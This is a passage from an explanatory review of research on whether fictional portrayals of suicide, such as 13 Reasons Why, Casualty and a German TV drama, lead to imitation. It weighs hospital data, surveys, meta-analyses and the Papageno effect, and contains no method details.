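Other hospital studies also suggest an increase, though some are weak. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* describes a national study by Le and colleagues in which emergency visits for suicidal behaviour rose in the first or second month among boys and girls, while hospital admissions rose only among girls. A study of 775 admissions to one children's hospital in Oklahoma also found an increase. In a survey of fourteen paediatric emergency services, 40% reported at least one patient who had apparently copied the series, but these are case reports with nothing to compare them with.

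In Sinyor and colleagues' later study of emergency visits in Ontario, from 2022, the size of the increase again depends heavily on the baseline. Visits for self-harm at ages 10 to 19 were up by 290, or 25.4%, on the previous year, but by only 60 on a forecast that allowed for the existing trend. Visits among people aged 30 to 45, who were not the target audience for a high-school drama, had also risen by 21.2% on the previous year. Most of the increase at all ages was therefore part of a broader rise, but a smaller excess among the young, and among girls and women, remained after the adjustment for the trend.

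### What viewers reported

Other researchers surveyed viewers, and two teams surveyed psychiatric patients. Hong and colleagues questioned 87 young people who had come to a psychiatric emergency department with a suicide-related concern. About half had seen the series, and 51% of those viewers believed it had raised their risk of suicide. Viewers who identified more with Hannah had more severe symptoms. Nesi and colleagues surveyed 242 adolescents on a psychiatric ward. Viewers were two and a half times as likely as non-viewers to have injured themselves without suicidal intent in the past year, but no more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide.

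These results show that some very vulnerable young people watched the series and felt worse for it. They can't establish how often this happened, because young people whom the series helped or didn't affect were less likely to be in hospital. Those who were already injuring themselves may also have been more drawn to a story about suicide.

Swedo and colleagues studied a much broader sample, 15,083 students at 34 public schools in a part of Ohio with a recent cluster of suicides. Students who had watched the series before the cluster were no more likely than others to report suicidal thoughts or attempts. Those who watched during it had 1.4 times the odds of reporting suicidal thoughts, but their odds of reporting attempts were not higher. Perhaps the series did more harm where suicide was already on many people's minds, or perhaps the students most upset by the deaths sought out a story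 about suicide.

Some surveys produced more favourable results. Zimerman and colleagues recruited 21,062 adolescents in Brazil and the United States through Facebook. Among those with a history of suicidal thoughts, 59.2% reported fewer such thoughts after watching and 16.5% reported more. But they had all watched every episode, and most people who found the series unbearable would have stopped before the end. People with a history of suicidal thoughts also often improve with time, even without watching the series.

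Arendt, Scherr and colleagues (2019), including Romer, surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 about ten days before the second season's release in 2018 and again a month after it. People who watched the whole season were at lower risk of suicide afterward than those who didn't watch at all, and were more willing to help someone in a crisis. Those who started the season but didn't finish it fared worse, and Romer notes that this was especially true of people who were already vulnerable.

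The season may have helped viewers who watched it to the end, as a story with a Papageno effect would. But viewers were not randomly assigned to finish it, and some may have stopped because they were already getting worse. The team could use the first survey to account for how people had felt beforehand, but not for what happened to them in the following weeks.

If the same thing happened with the first season, many of the most vulnerable viewers may never have reached the final episode, where Hannah dies. The scene that caused most of the outrage would then have done less of the harm than people assumed, and cutting it would have prevented less of it. But the second season isn't a very good guide to the first, because it came with more warnings and Netflix had promoted sources of help before its release.

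Use of an American crisis text line rose briefly after the first season, then fell 12.7% below the expected level over the first eighteen days. It rose after the second season. The fall might mean that fewer people were in crisis, as Romer's side of the argument tends to assume, or that a story in which asking for help achieves nothing had discouraged people from asking. Google searches containing the word "suicide" rose by 19% in the nineteen days after the first season, but they included searches about both helplines and ways of dying, so they don't settle the matter either.

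### Netflix's defence

Netflix responded to the studies of deaths much as Romer did. According to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), the company said that teenage suicide had been increasing for years and that suicides among girls had also spiked in November 2016 and March 2017, before anyone could have watched. These are fair points about the data, even though Netflix had an interest in making them. However, Romer found no rise in March among girls aged 10 to 17.

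The makers of the series argued that it had done good. Audacy's *Suicide uptick occurred among teens and tweens following '13 Reasons Why'* quotes the show's creator, Brian Yorkey, and the psychiatrist Rebecca Hedrick as saying that viewers around the world had found the courage to talk about their problems. It also describes an editorial by the Harvard biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele and two colleagues, who thought the series may well have caused extra suicides but might also have benefits, such as reducing bullying.

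Some of the evidence for benefits comes from a survey that Netflix commissioned from researchers at Northwestern University, which covered 5,400 teenagers, young adults and parents in several countries. Most of the teenagers said that the series had helped them understand depression and suicide better, and many had talked to their parents about these subjects. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* counts three papers from this group that Netflix indirectly funded, all of which emphasise positive effects. The funding doesn't make the answers false, but the original survey reported no outcomes related to suicide itself, so it can't offset the evidence on self-harm and deaths. Young people may have learned something from the series even if it endangered a small number of them.

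Favourable findings also came from outside that group. Ferguson, a psychologist who has long been sceptical of claims about harmful media, surveyed 174 young people and found fewer depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts among those who had watched the series. However, the survey was small and conducted only once, and those who chose to watch may already have differed from those who did not.

The family of a girl who had died by suicide sued Netflix, arguing that the company had not warned viewers adequately about *13 Reasons Why* and that its recommendation system had steered vulnerable young people towards the series. In January 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed the case under a state law that protects speech on public issues. The judge did not decide whether the series had caused the death.

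### How much harm did the series do?

The series probably did lead to more self-harm among teenage girls for a month or two. Felton's results have all three signs of imitation, and the Ontario emergency data show a smaller excess after allowing for the trend. The lack of a clear rise in girls' deaths is only weak evidence against this. If suicides among American girls aged 10 to 17 had also risen by 14%, there would have been about five extra deaths in April, slightly less than the usual chance variation of six.

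It's much harder to say whether the series caused deaths. The April 2017 figure was unusually high, and the best guess from the first model in Bridge and colleagues' paper is about 43 more deaths than expected. But most of the excess was among boys, whose suicides had already risen in March, and some rise is normal at that time of year. The series could have caused a good part of the April excess or none of it. Their larger figure of 195 deserves less confidence, because most of those deaths came after April, when the size of the excess depends heavily on the assumed trend. (The pooled estimate of an 18% rise after fictional portrayals rests on two of these studies, so the same doubts apply to it.)

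Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues called for studies in other countries where many people watch Netflix. Studies in the southern hemisphere would be especially useful. Australian and Brazilian teenagers could watch the series at the same time as Americans, but April is in autumn there and the school year runs on a different calendar. A jump in weekly suicides there in early April 2017, with no similar jump in other years, would be hard to attribute to spring.

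## What do studies of other films and programmes show?

If fiction in general leads to imitation, suicides should also have risen after other stories. Researchers have been testing this since the 1970s, mostly with soap operas, television films and drama series. Broadcast television was easier to study than streaming because most viewers watched a programme when it went out, but researchers still disagreed about nearly every case.

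### Soap operas and eight wrong dates

In 1982 Phillips moved on from newspapers to fiction and reported that American suicides rose after daytime soap operas ran suicide stories in 1977. Certain kinds of fatal accident also became more common, which would make sense if some of them were hidden suicides.

Kessler and Stipp (1984) discovered that Phillips had taken the dates of the soap opera stories from newspaper summaries, and that 8 of the 13 were wrong. These errors were enough to invalidate the result. If a story aired on a Friday but was dated to the Monday before, deaths from Tuesday to Thursday would count as following a story that nobody had yet seen. Kessler and Stipp corrected the dates, added several stories that Phillips had missed and counted deaths day by day. They found no evidence that the stories had led to deaths.

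The corrected study isn't strong evidence that soap operas are harmless. According to the 2021 review by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, only 2 of its 15 stories featured a fatal attempt, and the count covered only the day of the broadcast and the three days after it. Kessler and Stipp could easily have missed an effect that took a week to appear, or one that occurs only when a character dies.

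### Television films

The next dispute, in which Phillips was the sceptic, concerned *Impact of Suicide in Television Movies* (Gould and Shaffer, 1986). Gould and Shaffer examined four films shown on American television between October 1984 and February 1985. Three were about teenagers' suicides, and the fourth was about a teenager trying to prevent his father's. They compared suicides and suicide attempts among people aged 19 or younger in greater New York in the two weeks before and after each film. Attempts averaged 22 in the two weeks after a film, against 14 in the two weeks before. Deaths exceeded the predicted number after three of the four films. Gould and Shaffer thought it unlikely that the increases arose merely because hospitals and medical examiners had become more alert to suicide.

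Two of the films aired so close together that the fortnight after the first overlapped with the fortnight before the second. If anything, the overlap would hide a real effect, because any attempts the first film caused would raise the baseline for the second. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left both films out when they pooled the results. The small numbers are a more serious weakness. Few teenagers in one metropolitan area die by suicide in any two weeks, so chance can produce large percentage changes.

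Phillips and a colleague, Paight, repeated the test for three of the films in California and Pennsylvania. According to Viadero's *Studies Shed New Light on Teen-Age Suicides* (1987), teenage suicides there fell slightly after the broadcasts, and there was still no overall rise when the New York deaths were added. Shaffer replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Link Between TV Movies, Youth Suicide Disputed* (1987) that the New York study had also counted attempts, which are much more common than deaths. His team had since checked three more cities and found a rise in Cleveland but none in Los Angeles or Dallas. Shaffer suggested the effect depended on local circumstances, such as how many stations carried the films and whether schools held seminars about them. He may be right, but chance could also produce a rise in two cities out of four.

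*Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects* (Berman, 1988) used a nationwide sample of suicides and found no increase after three films, two of which Gould and Shaffer had also studied. After one film, there was some sign that people had imitated the method shown. If Berman ran one such test per film, chance alone would give at least one positive result about 14% of the time. If the imitation was real, people had probably switched methods, since the total number of suicides did not rise.

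These failures to confirm the New York result are weaker evidence than they seem, because teenage suicide is rare. Viadero puts suicides among Americans aged 15 to 19 at about 1,700 a year, which is about 65 in a fortnight, or 196 in the fortnights after three films. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by 14, or 7%. A real increase of 7% could therefore go unnoticed even in a complete national count, and Berman had only a sample.

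California and Pennsylvania had about a sixth of the American population, so perhaps 33 of those 196 deaths occurred there. Gould and Shaffer had reported increases of as much as 50% in New York. That would have meant about 16 more deaths in the two states, which would probably have been visible, but an increase of 7% would have added only two. The two follow-up studies are a good reason to doubt the large effect, but they can't rule out a small one.

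### A German series shown twice

The most striking result of the period came from Germany, where Schmidtke and Häfner (1988), in *The Werther effect after television films*, studied a six-part weekly drama about the suicide of a 19-year-old male student. The broadcaster ZDF showed it in 1981 and again in 1982. The student dies in the first episode, and the rest of the series is about why. *13 Reasons Why* has much the same structure.

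The repeat allowed the researchers to use an ABABA design, in which A is a normal period and B is a period with the broadcast. They could check whether deaths rose in both B periods and fell back in the A periods that followed. An unrelated event could easily coincide with one broadcast, but is much less likely to coincide with both.

Suicides by the method shown rose by as much as 175% among males aged 15 to 19 over periods of up to 70 days after the first episode. The rise was smaller in older groups, and there was none among men over 40 or women over 30. The rise also lasted longest among people close to the student's age. Imitation through identification is one of the few explanations that fit this pattern.

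Among younger men, the larger increase also followed the showing with the larger audience. (The journal's synopsis of *The Werther Effect After Television Films* refers to men over 30 here, but another abstract refers to men under 30, which fits the other results better.) This pattern adds only a little evidence, since with two showings it would occur half the time by chance.

Schmidtke and Häfner overstated their findings when they wrote that they had proved the Werther effect for fictional models. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias, for problems such as not adjusting for long-term trends. The largest percentage also comes from a narrow age group, in which a rise from 4 deaths to 11 would be 175%. And the figures cover only the method shown, so by themselves they can't rule out that some people switched from other methods. Still, the age pattern makes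 this better evidence of imitation than anything in the American studies of television films.

### An episode of Casualty

Most researchers chose their programme after it had aired. Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (1999) learned in advance that an episode of *Casualty*, a BBC hospital drama, would feature a suicide attempt by a pilot in his thirties, so they could recruit hospitals before the broadcast on 2 November 1996. Forty-nine emergency departments and psychiatric services in the United Kingdom supplied weekly patient counts for the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The counts included 4,403 patients, all with one broad type of self-harm that included the method shown.

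The number of patients rose by 17% in the first week (95% interval 7% to 28%) and by 9% in the second (0% to 19%), then returned to its earlier level in the third. Cases involving the method shown rose by 19% and then 23%. Other cases rose less, and only among women in the first week. For the method shown, the increase was greatest at ages 25 to 34, the group closest in age to the pilot. The overall increase was slightly larger among women than men. The character was a man, but more women than men watched *Casualty*.

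Deaths by the method shown did not rise. England and Wales had 34 in the three weeks before the broadcast and 26 in a comparable period afterwards. These figures include accidents and deaths of undetermined cause as well as suicides. With numbers this small, the study could not have detected an increase of the size seen in hospital visits.

Hawton and colleagues also found out whether the patients had seen the programme, which population studies usually can't do. Clinicians completed questionnaires on 1,047 of them. Among viewers of *Casualty*, the number using the method shown roughly doubled after the episode, while non-viewers' choices hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the episode influenced how some people harmed themselves. But a few patients said the episode had put them off that method.

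It is less clear whether the episode made more people harm themselves. Of the 32 patients who had seen it and came to hospital in the first week, 20%, or about six people, said it had influenced their decision to harm themselves. This figure relies on their own accounts of their motives during a crisis.

A rough calculation also suggests that viewers accounted for only part of the rise. In the weeks before the broadcast, about 16% of patients had watched the previous episode. In the week after it, 18% had seen the one with the suicide attempt. Suppose that 100 patients came in a normal week, 16 of them viewers, and that 117 came in the week after the broadcast. If all 17 extra patients had been viewers, 33 of the 117 (28%) would have been viewers. At 18%, only about 21 were, so viewers account for about 5 of the 17.

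Some of the others may have heard about the episode from friends. Hospitals in the questionnaire study returned forms for only 55% of their patients, and the viewers may have been harder to reach. But something besides the programme may well have caused part of the increase. The three-week baseline was too short to show whether numbers are normally high in early November. The team checked for other publicity and found nothing that fitted the dates well. A soap opera showed another attempt six days after the *Casualty* episode, too late to explain most of the first week's rise.

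Earlier British results were less clear. Researchers had studied a 1986 episode of *EastEnders* and an episode of *Casualty* that the BBC showed twice in 1993. Hawton and colleagues wrote that recent British research had found either no evidence of an effect or equivocal effects. In Edinburgh, suicides did not increase significantly after *The Befrienders*, an eleven-part BBC series from 1972 about the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity.

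### Books

Almost all of this research is about films and programmes, although the debate began with a novel. In *The werther effect revisited*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) used Google's collection of scanned books to build an index of how much books dealt with suicide, and compared it with American suicide rates from 1950 to 2000.

They applied a Granger causality test, which checks whether the past of one series helps to predict another. In its simplest form, the test fits this equation:

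$$S_t = a + bS_{t-1} + cB_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the suicide rate in year $t$, $B_{t-1}$ is the book index for the year before, $a$ is a constant and $e_t$ is the prediction error. If $c$ is reliably different from zero, the book index improves the prediction based on the previous year's suicide rate. Chen and colleagues found that, after allowing for suicide in the *New York Times* and in films, suicide in nonfiction books predicted suicide rates but suicide in fiction did not.

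The test's name is misleading, because the test establishes prediction, not cause. A change in society might lead novelists to write about suicide in one year and raise suicides in the next. The result for fiction is also weak evidence about the Werther effect. An index of what is in books doesn't measure how many people read them, so one very popular novel would barely affect it, and a rise in deaths lasting a few weeks would be hard to find in yearly rates. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that ordinary changes in how often novels deal with suicide have little effect on national rates, whereas Goethe's critics were worried about a single bestseller.

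### Putting the studies together

Combining studies this small can make the results more precise, but it has not ended the disagreement, because reviewers differ about which studies to combine. An early review, Pirkis and Blood's *A Review of the Literature Regarding Film and Television Drama Portrayals*, called the evidence equivocal but found some support for imitation. Most of the studies it covered had found unexpected rises or mixed results.

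The most sceptical paper, Ferguson's *13 Reasons Why Not* (2019), concluded that the evidence could not support the claim that fictional suicides lead to contagion among viewers. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen cited this result in *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors* when they described the evidence as mixed.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that Ferguson combined studies that don't measure the same thing. Ferguson pooled randomised experiments with counts across whole populations, and measures of deaths with measures of depressive symptoms. Suppose ten experiments find that a film leaves volunteers' moods unchanged, and two population studies find 10% more deaths. The average of the twelve is close to zero, but that is no reason to doubt the extra deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues add that Ferguson left out several important studies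 and did not formally grade the quality of the rest.

These are good reasons not to treat Ferguson's average as an estimate of the effect on suicide. But the critics overstate Ferguson's conclusion when they describe it as a finding that fiction has no impact on suicidal behaviour. In the sentence that VanderWeele and colleagues quote, Ferguson claims only that the evidence doesn't establish an impact, and the studies described so far largely support that weaker claim.

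Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues were much stricter in their own review, and kept only 12 studies from 6,938 search results. Each study compared total suicides or suicide attempts before and after a fictional portrayal. They pooled deaths and attempts separately, first using only the studies at moderate risk of bias and then adding those at serious risk.

| Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
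|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 2 at moderate risk | 1.18 | 1.09 to 1.27 |
| Suicides | 2 at moderate risk, 4 at serious risk | 1.18 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| Attempts | 2 at moderate risk | 1.33 | 0.84 to 2.09 |
| Attempts | 2 at moderate risk, 4 at serious risk | 1.25 | 1.07 to 1.47 |

The first row gives the review's main result, which comes from two studies of *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Ontario. It is therefore an estimate for one series rather than for fiction in general, and the uncertainty about trends and seasons in those studies applies to it. The second row covers more programmes. Its ratio is the same, but the interval is wider and extends to no effect.

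More data usually narrows an interval. Here it widened because the added studies disagreed with each other. The reviewers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one programme to another. In such a model, each study has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard error of study $i$ (the uncertainty due to chance) and $\tau^2$ measures how much the true effects vary. When $\tau^2$ is small, the large and precise studies dominate. When it is large, all the studies count almost equally and the average becomes very uncertain.

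The 1.33 for attempts, for example, is an average of two studies. In the *Casualty* study, the number of patients rose by 7% over the full three weeks, from 2,127 to 2,276. The other study, from a children's hospital in Oklahoma after *13 Reasons Why*, must have found a far larger increase for the average to reach 33%. Because the two results differed so much, the one hospital in Oklahoma counted nearly as much as the 49 in the *Casualty* study. An average of two such different results, from different countries and twenty years apart, is hard to apply to any other programme.

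Niederkrotenthaler and Sinyor, who co-wrote the review, had led the two studies behind its main result. Niederkrotenthaler was also one of the two people who graded every study's risk of bias. Both facts are disclosed in the review, but people with no stake in the result should have assigned the grades, because the grades determined which studies it was based on.

The reviewers' rules also kept some contrary results out. When several papers covered the same programme in the same place, the reviewers used only one, to avoid counting the same deaths twice. They cite Phillips and Paight's paper and Romer's reanalysis of the Netflix data as examples of overlap, and neither is among the twelve. This makes statistical sense, but the pooled figure therefore doesn't reflect disputes over how to analyse the same deaths. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias, which are another reason to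 suspect that the true average is lower. All six studies of attempts, for example, estimated an increase.

The most recent overview, from Quebec's public health institute, is Ferguson and Roberge's *Influence des représentations du suicide dans les œuvres de fiction* (2025). It summarised five reviews covering 65 separate studies, with a focus on people under 25. (Yan Ferguson is not the psychologist who wrote the sceptical review.) Four of the five reviews concluded that fictional portrayals were associated with more suicides and suicide attempts. Only two found an association with suicidal thoughts, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*.

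Four of the five reviews agreed, but the reviews often drew on the same studies, so these are not four independent confirmations. Ferguson and Roberge acknowledge this overlap and advise caution. They rated two of the reviews as high quality, two as low and one as very low. The reviews also covered very mixed material, including documentaries and heavy metal music as well as films and series. The synthesis fairly summarises what reviewers have concluded, but it adds no new evidence about whether those conclusions are right.

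### Is the evidence stronger for news?

Ferguson and Roberge regard the link between news reporting and suicide as well established and the link with fiction as less settled. An earlier review of news reporting by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rise by 8 to 18% in the one or two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide. The estimate for fiction is 18%, the top of that range, so the effect of fiction is not obviously smaller. However, that estimate is based on one series, while the news estimate draws on many celebrities.

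The percentages also cover different groups, the general population for news and the young people at whom the series was aimed for fiction. About 3,000 Americans aged 10 to 64 died by suicide each month in the years around the release of *13 Reasons Why*, so a rise of 8% would mean about 240 more deaths in a month. Niederkrotenthaler's team estimated 94 extra deaths among young people in the United States in the three months after the series was released.

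People also compare news and fiction using figures from the sociologist Steven Stack's reviews, which are easy to misread. Stack (2005), in *Suicide in the media*, analysed 419 findings from 55 studies of real suicides in the media. A finding of imitation was 5.27 times more likely in studies that covered the suicides of famous entertainers or politicians, and 79% less likely in studies of television stories. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a later literature review, cites a figure of 82% less likely for television compared with newspapers. Stack was measuring how often researchers found an effect, not how large it was, so these figures don't mean that a celebrity's suicide causes 5.27 times as many deaths or that television is 82% less harmful.

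Counting positive findings can mislead, because small studies often miss real effects. Suppose that newspaper stories and television films both raise suicides by exactly 5%. A researcher who studies newspaper stories with national records, and expects 4,000 deaths, should see 200 extra. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 63, so the researcher will usually detect the effect. A researcher who studies a film in one city, and expects 50 deaths, should see only two or three extra. Chance typically moves that count by about seven, so this researcher will nearly always miss the effect. A reviewer who counted positive findings would then wrongly conclude that newspaper stories were far more dangerous. Many of the older studies of fiction were this small, which probably partly explains why they found effects less often.

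The evidence on news is also less consistent when the stories are not about celebrities. Phillips and Carstensen (1986), in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide*, examined 38 nationally televised news and feature stories from 1973 to 1979. In the week after these stories, 1,666 American teenagers died by suicide, about 7% more than the 1,555 expected. Adult suicides hardly changed. But Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988) extended the period to 1984 and found no significant association among teenagers over the whole period. From 1981 onwards, teenage suicides fell after such stories. Kessler, Downey and Stipp (1989) found no reliable association among adults in any of those years.

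Comparing television drama with news of celebrity suicides is unfair, because those are the news stories most likely to have an effect. Drama's effect doesn't seem much weaker than that of television news about suicide in general.

Real and fictional suicides may still differ in their effects. Ferguson, a sceptic, argued in a post for LSE (2020) that people are more likely to model themselves on real people than on invented ones. This is plausible, but the studies can't isolate this tendency, because real and fictional suicides also differ in how much publicity they get, how long it lasts and who hears about them. Ferguson also noted that several popular male performers died by suicide in the same period as *13 Reasons Why*, and that a study of the series had not allowed for this. If news of celebrity suicides raises the suicide rate by 8% or more, some deaths after April 2017 that researchers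 attributed to the series may have resulted from the news instead.

Phillips thought that repetition made the difference. News of a suicide appears on several channels and in the papers for days, while a television film of the 1980s was broadcast once. His study with Carstensen supports this, since suicides rose more after stories that more networks carried. If he is right, a long series should have more effect than a single film, and one that people can rewatch at any time might have more still. The German drama ran for six weeks, and *13 Reasons Why* lasts about thirteen hours.

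Another explanation is that researchers have grouped very different stories together as fiction. News reports of celebrity suicides are much alike, in that someone widely admired has died. The fictional portrayals studied include deaths, attempts that characters survive, attempts with unclear outcomes, and rescues. Three of the six studies of deaths in the 2021 review found a clear increase. Two were about *13 Reasons Why* and the third was about the German series, both dramas of several episodes about why one student had died by suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think that this kind of story is more dangerous than the mixed material in the older studies. They may be right, but the pattern rests on only two programmes, and they noticed it after seeing the results.

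## Which stories and viewers carry the most risk, and can a story protect?

Two dramas can't show which feature of a story does the harm, so researchers have also asked how a story could lead anyone to act. Their explanations lead to different predictions about which viewers are at risk and what a safer story would look like.

### How a story might lead someone to act

Researchers most often explain imitation with social learning theory, according to Ferguson and Roberge. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the theory, held that people learn behaviour by watching others. They are more likely to copy someone they identify with, especially if the behaviour seems to have desirable results. If so, Hannah Baker's death in *13 Reasons Why*, which makes the people she blames listen to her, should prompt more imitation than a fictional death that achieves nothing. The theory also predicts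 that viewers will copy characters who ask for help and get it, which is the main reason to hope that stories can protect people.

Identification is central to this theory, but writers mean different things by it. In *Who Identifies with Suicidal Film Characters?*, Till, Herberth and colleagues (2013) contrast the views of Bandura and the literary theorist Kenneth Burke. Bandura held that people identify with those who resemble them in sex, race, age or attractiveness, whereas Burke held that they identify with those who seem to share their values and view of reality.

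Researchers can test Bandura's version against death records, which give it some support. The German series had the most effect on young men close to the student's age, and *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, which covers 108 papers, reports that imitation tends to follow nationality, age and gender. Burke's version is much harder to test or refute, because death records don't show whose outlook a person shared. Bridge and colleagues used it to explain why *13 Reasons Why* might have affected mainly boys. But if a rise in suicides among either sex can be explained by identification, a rise in one of them is not strong evidence for the theory.

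A vivid scene may also make a method cognitively accessible, meaning that it comes to mind easily, for someone who would not otherwise have thought of it. In that case, the rise should be concentrated in the method shown, include people quite unlike the character, and fade as the memory does. A hopeful ending would do little to prevent it. The *Casualty* study fits this well, since viewers' use of the method shown roughly doubled. But the increase was greatest among people close to the pilot's age, which accessibility alone doesn't explain, so identification probably played a part too.

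Finally, a story might make suicide seem normal, romantic or effective. Viewers' attitudes would then change first, and the change should show up in surveys. This explanation gives no reason to expect a rise in one particular method. It is also the closest to the claim that stories change people's dispositions.

The little experimental evidence on attitudes points the other way. Unruh-Dawes, Wagler and Wells (2024), in *The Impact of Fictional Portrayals of Suicide on Viewers*, found that people considered suicide less acceptable after seeing a graphic fictional portrayal. The researchers were surprised, though the makers of *13 Reasons Why* had predicted something similar when they defended their scene. The study is weak evidence because it was a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample size or figures. Even a solid result of this kind would describe the average viewer and could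 miss a few who felt drawn to the scene.

### Which viewers are at risk?

Ferguson and Roberge found that identification with the suicidal character was the trait that studies most often linked to harm. Viewers who identified strongly with Hannah reported more suicidal thoughts. Other factors linked to harm were symptoms of mental illness before viewing, earlier suicidal thoughts, the suicide of someone the viewer knew, and a tendency to dissociate (to feel cut off from one's own thoughts or surroundings).

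Strong emotional reactions were another sign of risk. In one study, young people whose feelings changed markedly after *13 Reasons Why* were at higher risk of suicide than those who reported no change, even if the change was for the better. In another, viewers whose mood got worse were at higher risk, and they tended to have been depressed beforehand.

These findings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most come from surveys about a single series. Some viewers may identify strongly with Hannah because they already think about suicide, which would make identification a sign of existing risk rather than a cause of it. People with a history of suicidal thoughts are also more likely to have them next month, whatever they watch.

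Vulnerable viewers could suffer most of the harm even if a story raised everyone's risk by the same proportion. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 viewers are vulnerable and have a 50% chance of suicidal thoughts in a given month, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. If a film raised everyone's chance by a tenth, about five more vulnerable viewers and two others would have suicidal thoughts that month. Warnings and support should therefore go to vulnerable people whether or not a story affects them differently, but showing that it does would take an experiment.

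### Three films with different endings

In *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content*, Till, Strauss and colleagues (2015) carried out such an experiment with 95 adults in Vienna. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three Hollywood films about someone in a suicidal crisis. In *'Night, Mother*, the main character, Jessie, kills herself at the end. In *A Single Man*, the main character overcomes his crisis but then dies of natural causes, and in *Elizabethtown* he overcomes it and falls in love.

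Everyone answered questionnaires just before and just after the film. One covered reasons for staying alive, and the team scored it so that a higher number meant stronger suicidal tendencies. For safety, they excluded anyone who scored 106 or more, then split the remaining viewers into two groups at the middle score.

The film that ended in suicide made viewers below the middle score sadder but not more suicidal. They thought slightly better of themselves afterwards, perhaps because their own lives compared well with Jessie's. Viewers above the middle score reacted differently. In the table, an asterisk marks a change larger than chance would usually produce, and the numbers of viewers are calculated from the published averages.

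| Ending | Viewers above the middle score | Suicidal tendencies, before and after | Life satisfaction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 11 | 97.2 → 103.9* | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| Natural death | 17 | 96.7 → 101.0 | 25.8 → 25.4 |
| Recovery | 18 | 96.7 → 95.5 | 25.4 → 26.4* |

After *'Night, Mother*, these viewers' average score rose close to the level at which the team would have excluded them. The increase depended on how strongly they identified with Jessie. It was also unusual, because people selected for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time.

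But the result comes from 11 people. The team also tested 36 changes (six measures for three films in two groups), and about two would look significant by chance. Seven did, so chance can't easily explain them all, but it could explain one or two. When the team compared changes in suicidal tendencies across the three films, using all 95 viewers, the differences were well within what chance would produce.

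On average, viewers identified less with Jessie than with the heroes of the other two films. Those who did identify with her tended to have had higher suicidality scores before the film (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match). This supports the suspicion that part of the apparent effect of identification in surveys is risk that viewers already had.

The case for a protective ending is weaker still. Across all viewers, life satisfaction rose most after *Elizabethtown*, the film about recovery. Among the more vulnerable, however, it rose by 1.0 point after *Elizabethtown* and by 1.2 after the film about suicide, and only the 1.0-point rise was statistically significant. *Elizabethtown* did not significantly reduce suicidal tendencies in either group. Later papers have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiment. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025),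 for instance, cites it as a demonstration that fictional films can help prevent suicide.

The three films also differed in their plots, actors and tone, so the ending may not have caused the differences between them. An earlier experiment came closer to isolating a single scene. Till and Niederkrotenthaler, in *Suicide in Films*, showed 154 people who were not suicidal either a film about suicide, a censored version of it, or a drama without a suicide. Viewers' mood worsened in all three groups, their suicidal tendencies fell slightly, and censorship made no relevant difference. For most viewers, a film about suicide seems to have much the same effect as any other sad film. But the experiment included no suicidal viewers, the people censors would cut a scene to protect, so it can't show whether the cut protects them.

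### Where the Papageno effect comes from

The Papageno effect is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. Papageno fears he has lost the woman he loves and prepares to die, but three boys remind him that he has other options. The first evidence for the effect came from newspapers rather than fiction.

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, collected 497 articles about suicide from Austria's eleven largest newspapers over the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week starting at publication with the rate two weeks earlier, in the area where the paper reached more than a tenth of the population. They skipped the week in between because television might already have covered the story.

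Suicides tended to fall after the 26 articles about people who had considered suicide but had not attempted it, with a correlation of −0.15. The team also sorted all the articles into four types by content. Suicides fell on average only after the type about people who had mastered a crisis, by 0.08 deaths per 100,000 people, or a little less than one death per million.

Suicide rates rose after articles that quoted experts or gave contact details for a support service, both of which guidelines recommend. The researchers suggest that newspapers often include such information in sensational articles. Editors may also print helpline numbers and call experts because there has just been a run of suicides, in which case the deaths would explain the articles. But the same reasoning applies to the hopeful stories, which editors may be more likely to run when nothing alarming has happened. The articles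 also spanned only 26 weeks, so the same deaths counted towards many different articles, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

A later Canadian study, *Is the narrative the message?*, found the same pattern in a larger sample of 6,367 articles from the Toronto press between 2011 and 2014. Suicides increased after reports of a celebrity's suicide or of a method, and fell after articles that offered alternatives to suicide without describing any suicidal act. The repeated finding makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the articles caused the changes.

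### Trials of hopeful stories

Experiments can show whether a story protects viewers, at least against suicidal thoughts. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the individual records from eight randomised trials with 2,350 participants. Some participants read or watched an account of someone getting through a suicidal crisis, while the others got similar material about something else, such as vaccination or the Boy Scouts.

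The trials used different questionnaires, so the team converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{story}} - M_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

$M$ is a group's average score for suicidal thinking after the trial, and $s$ is the typical spread of scores between people. A negative $d$ means the group given the story had fewer suicidal thoughts.

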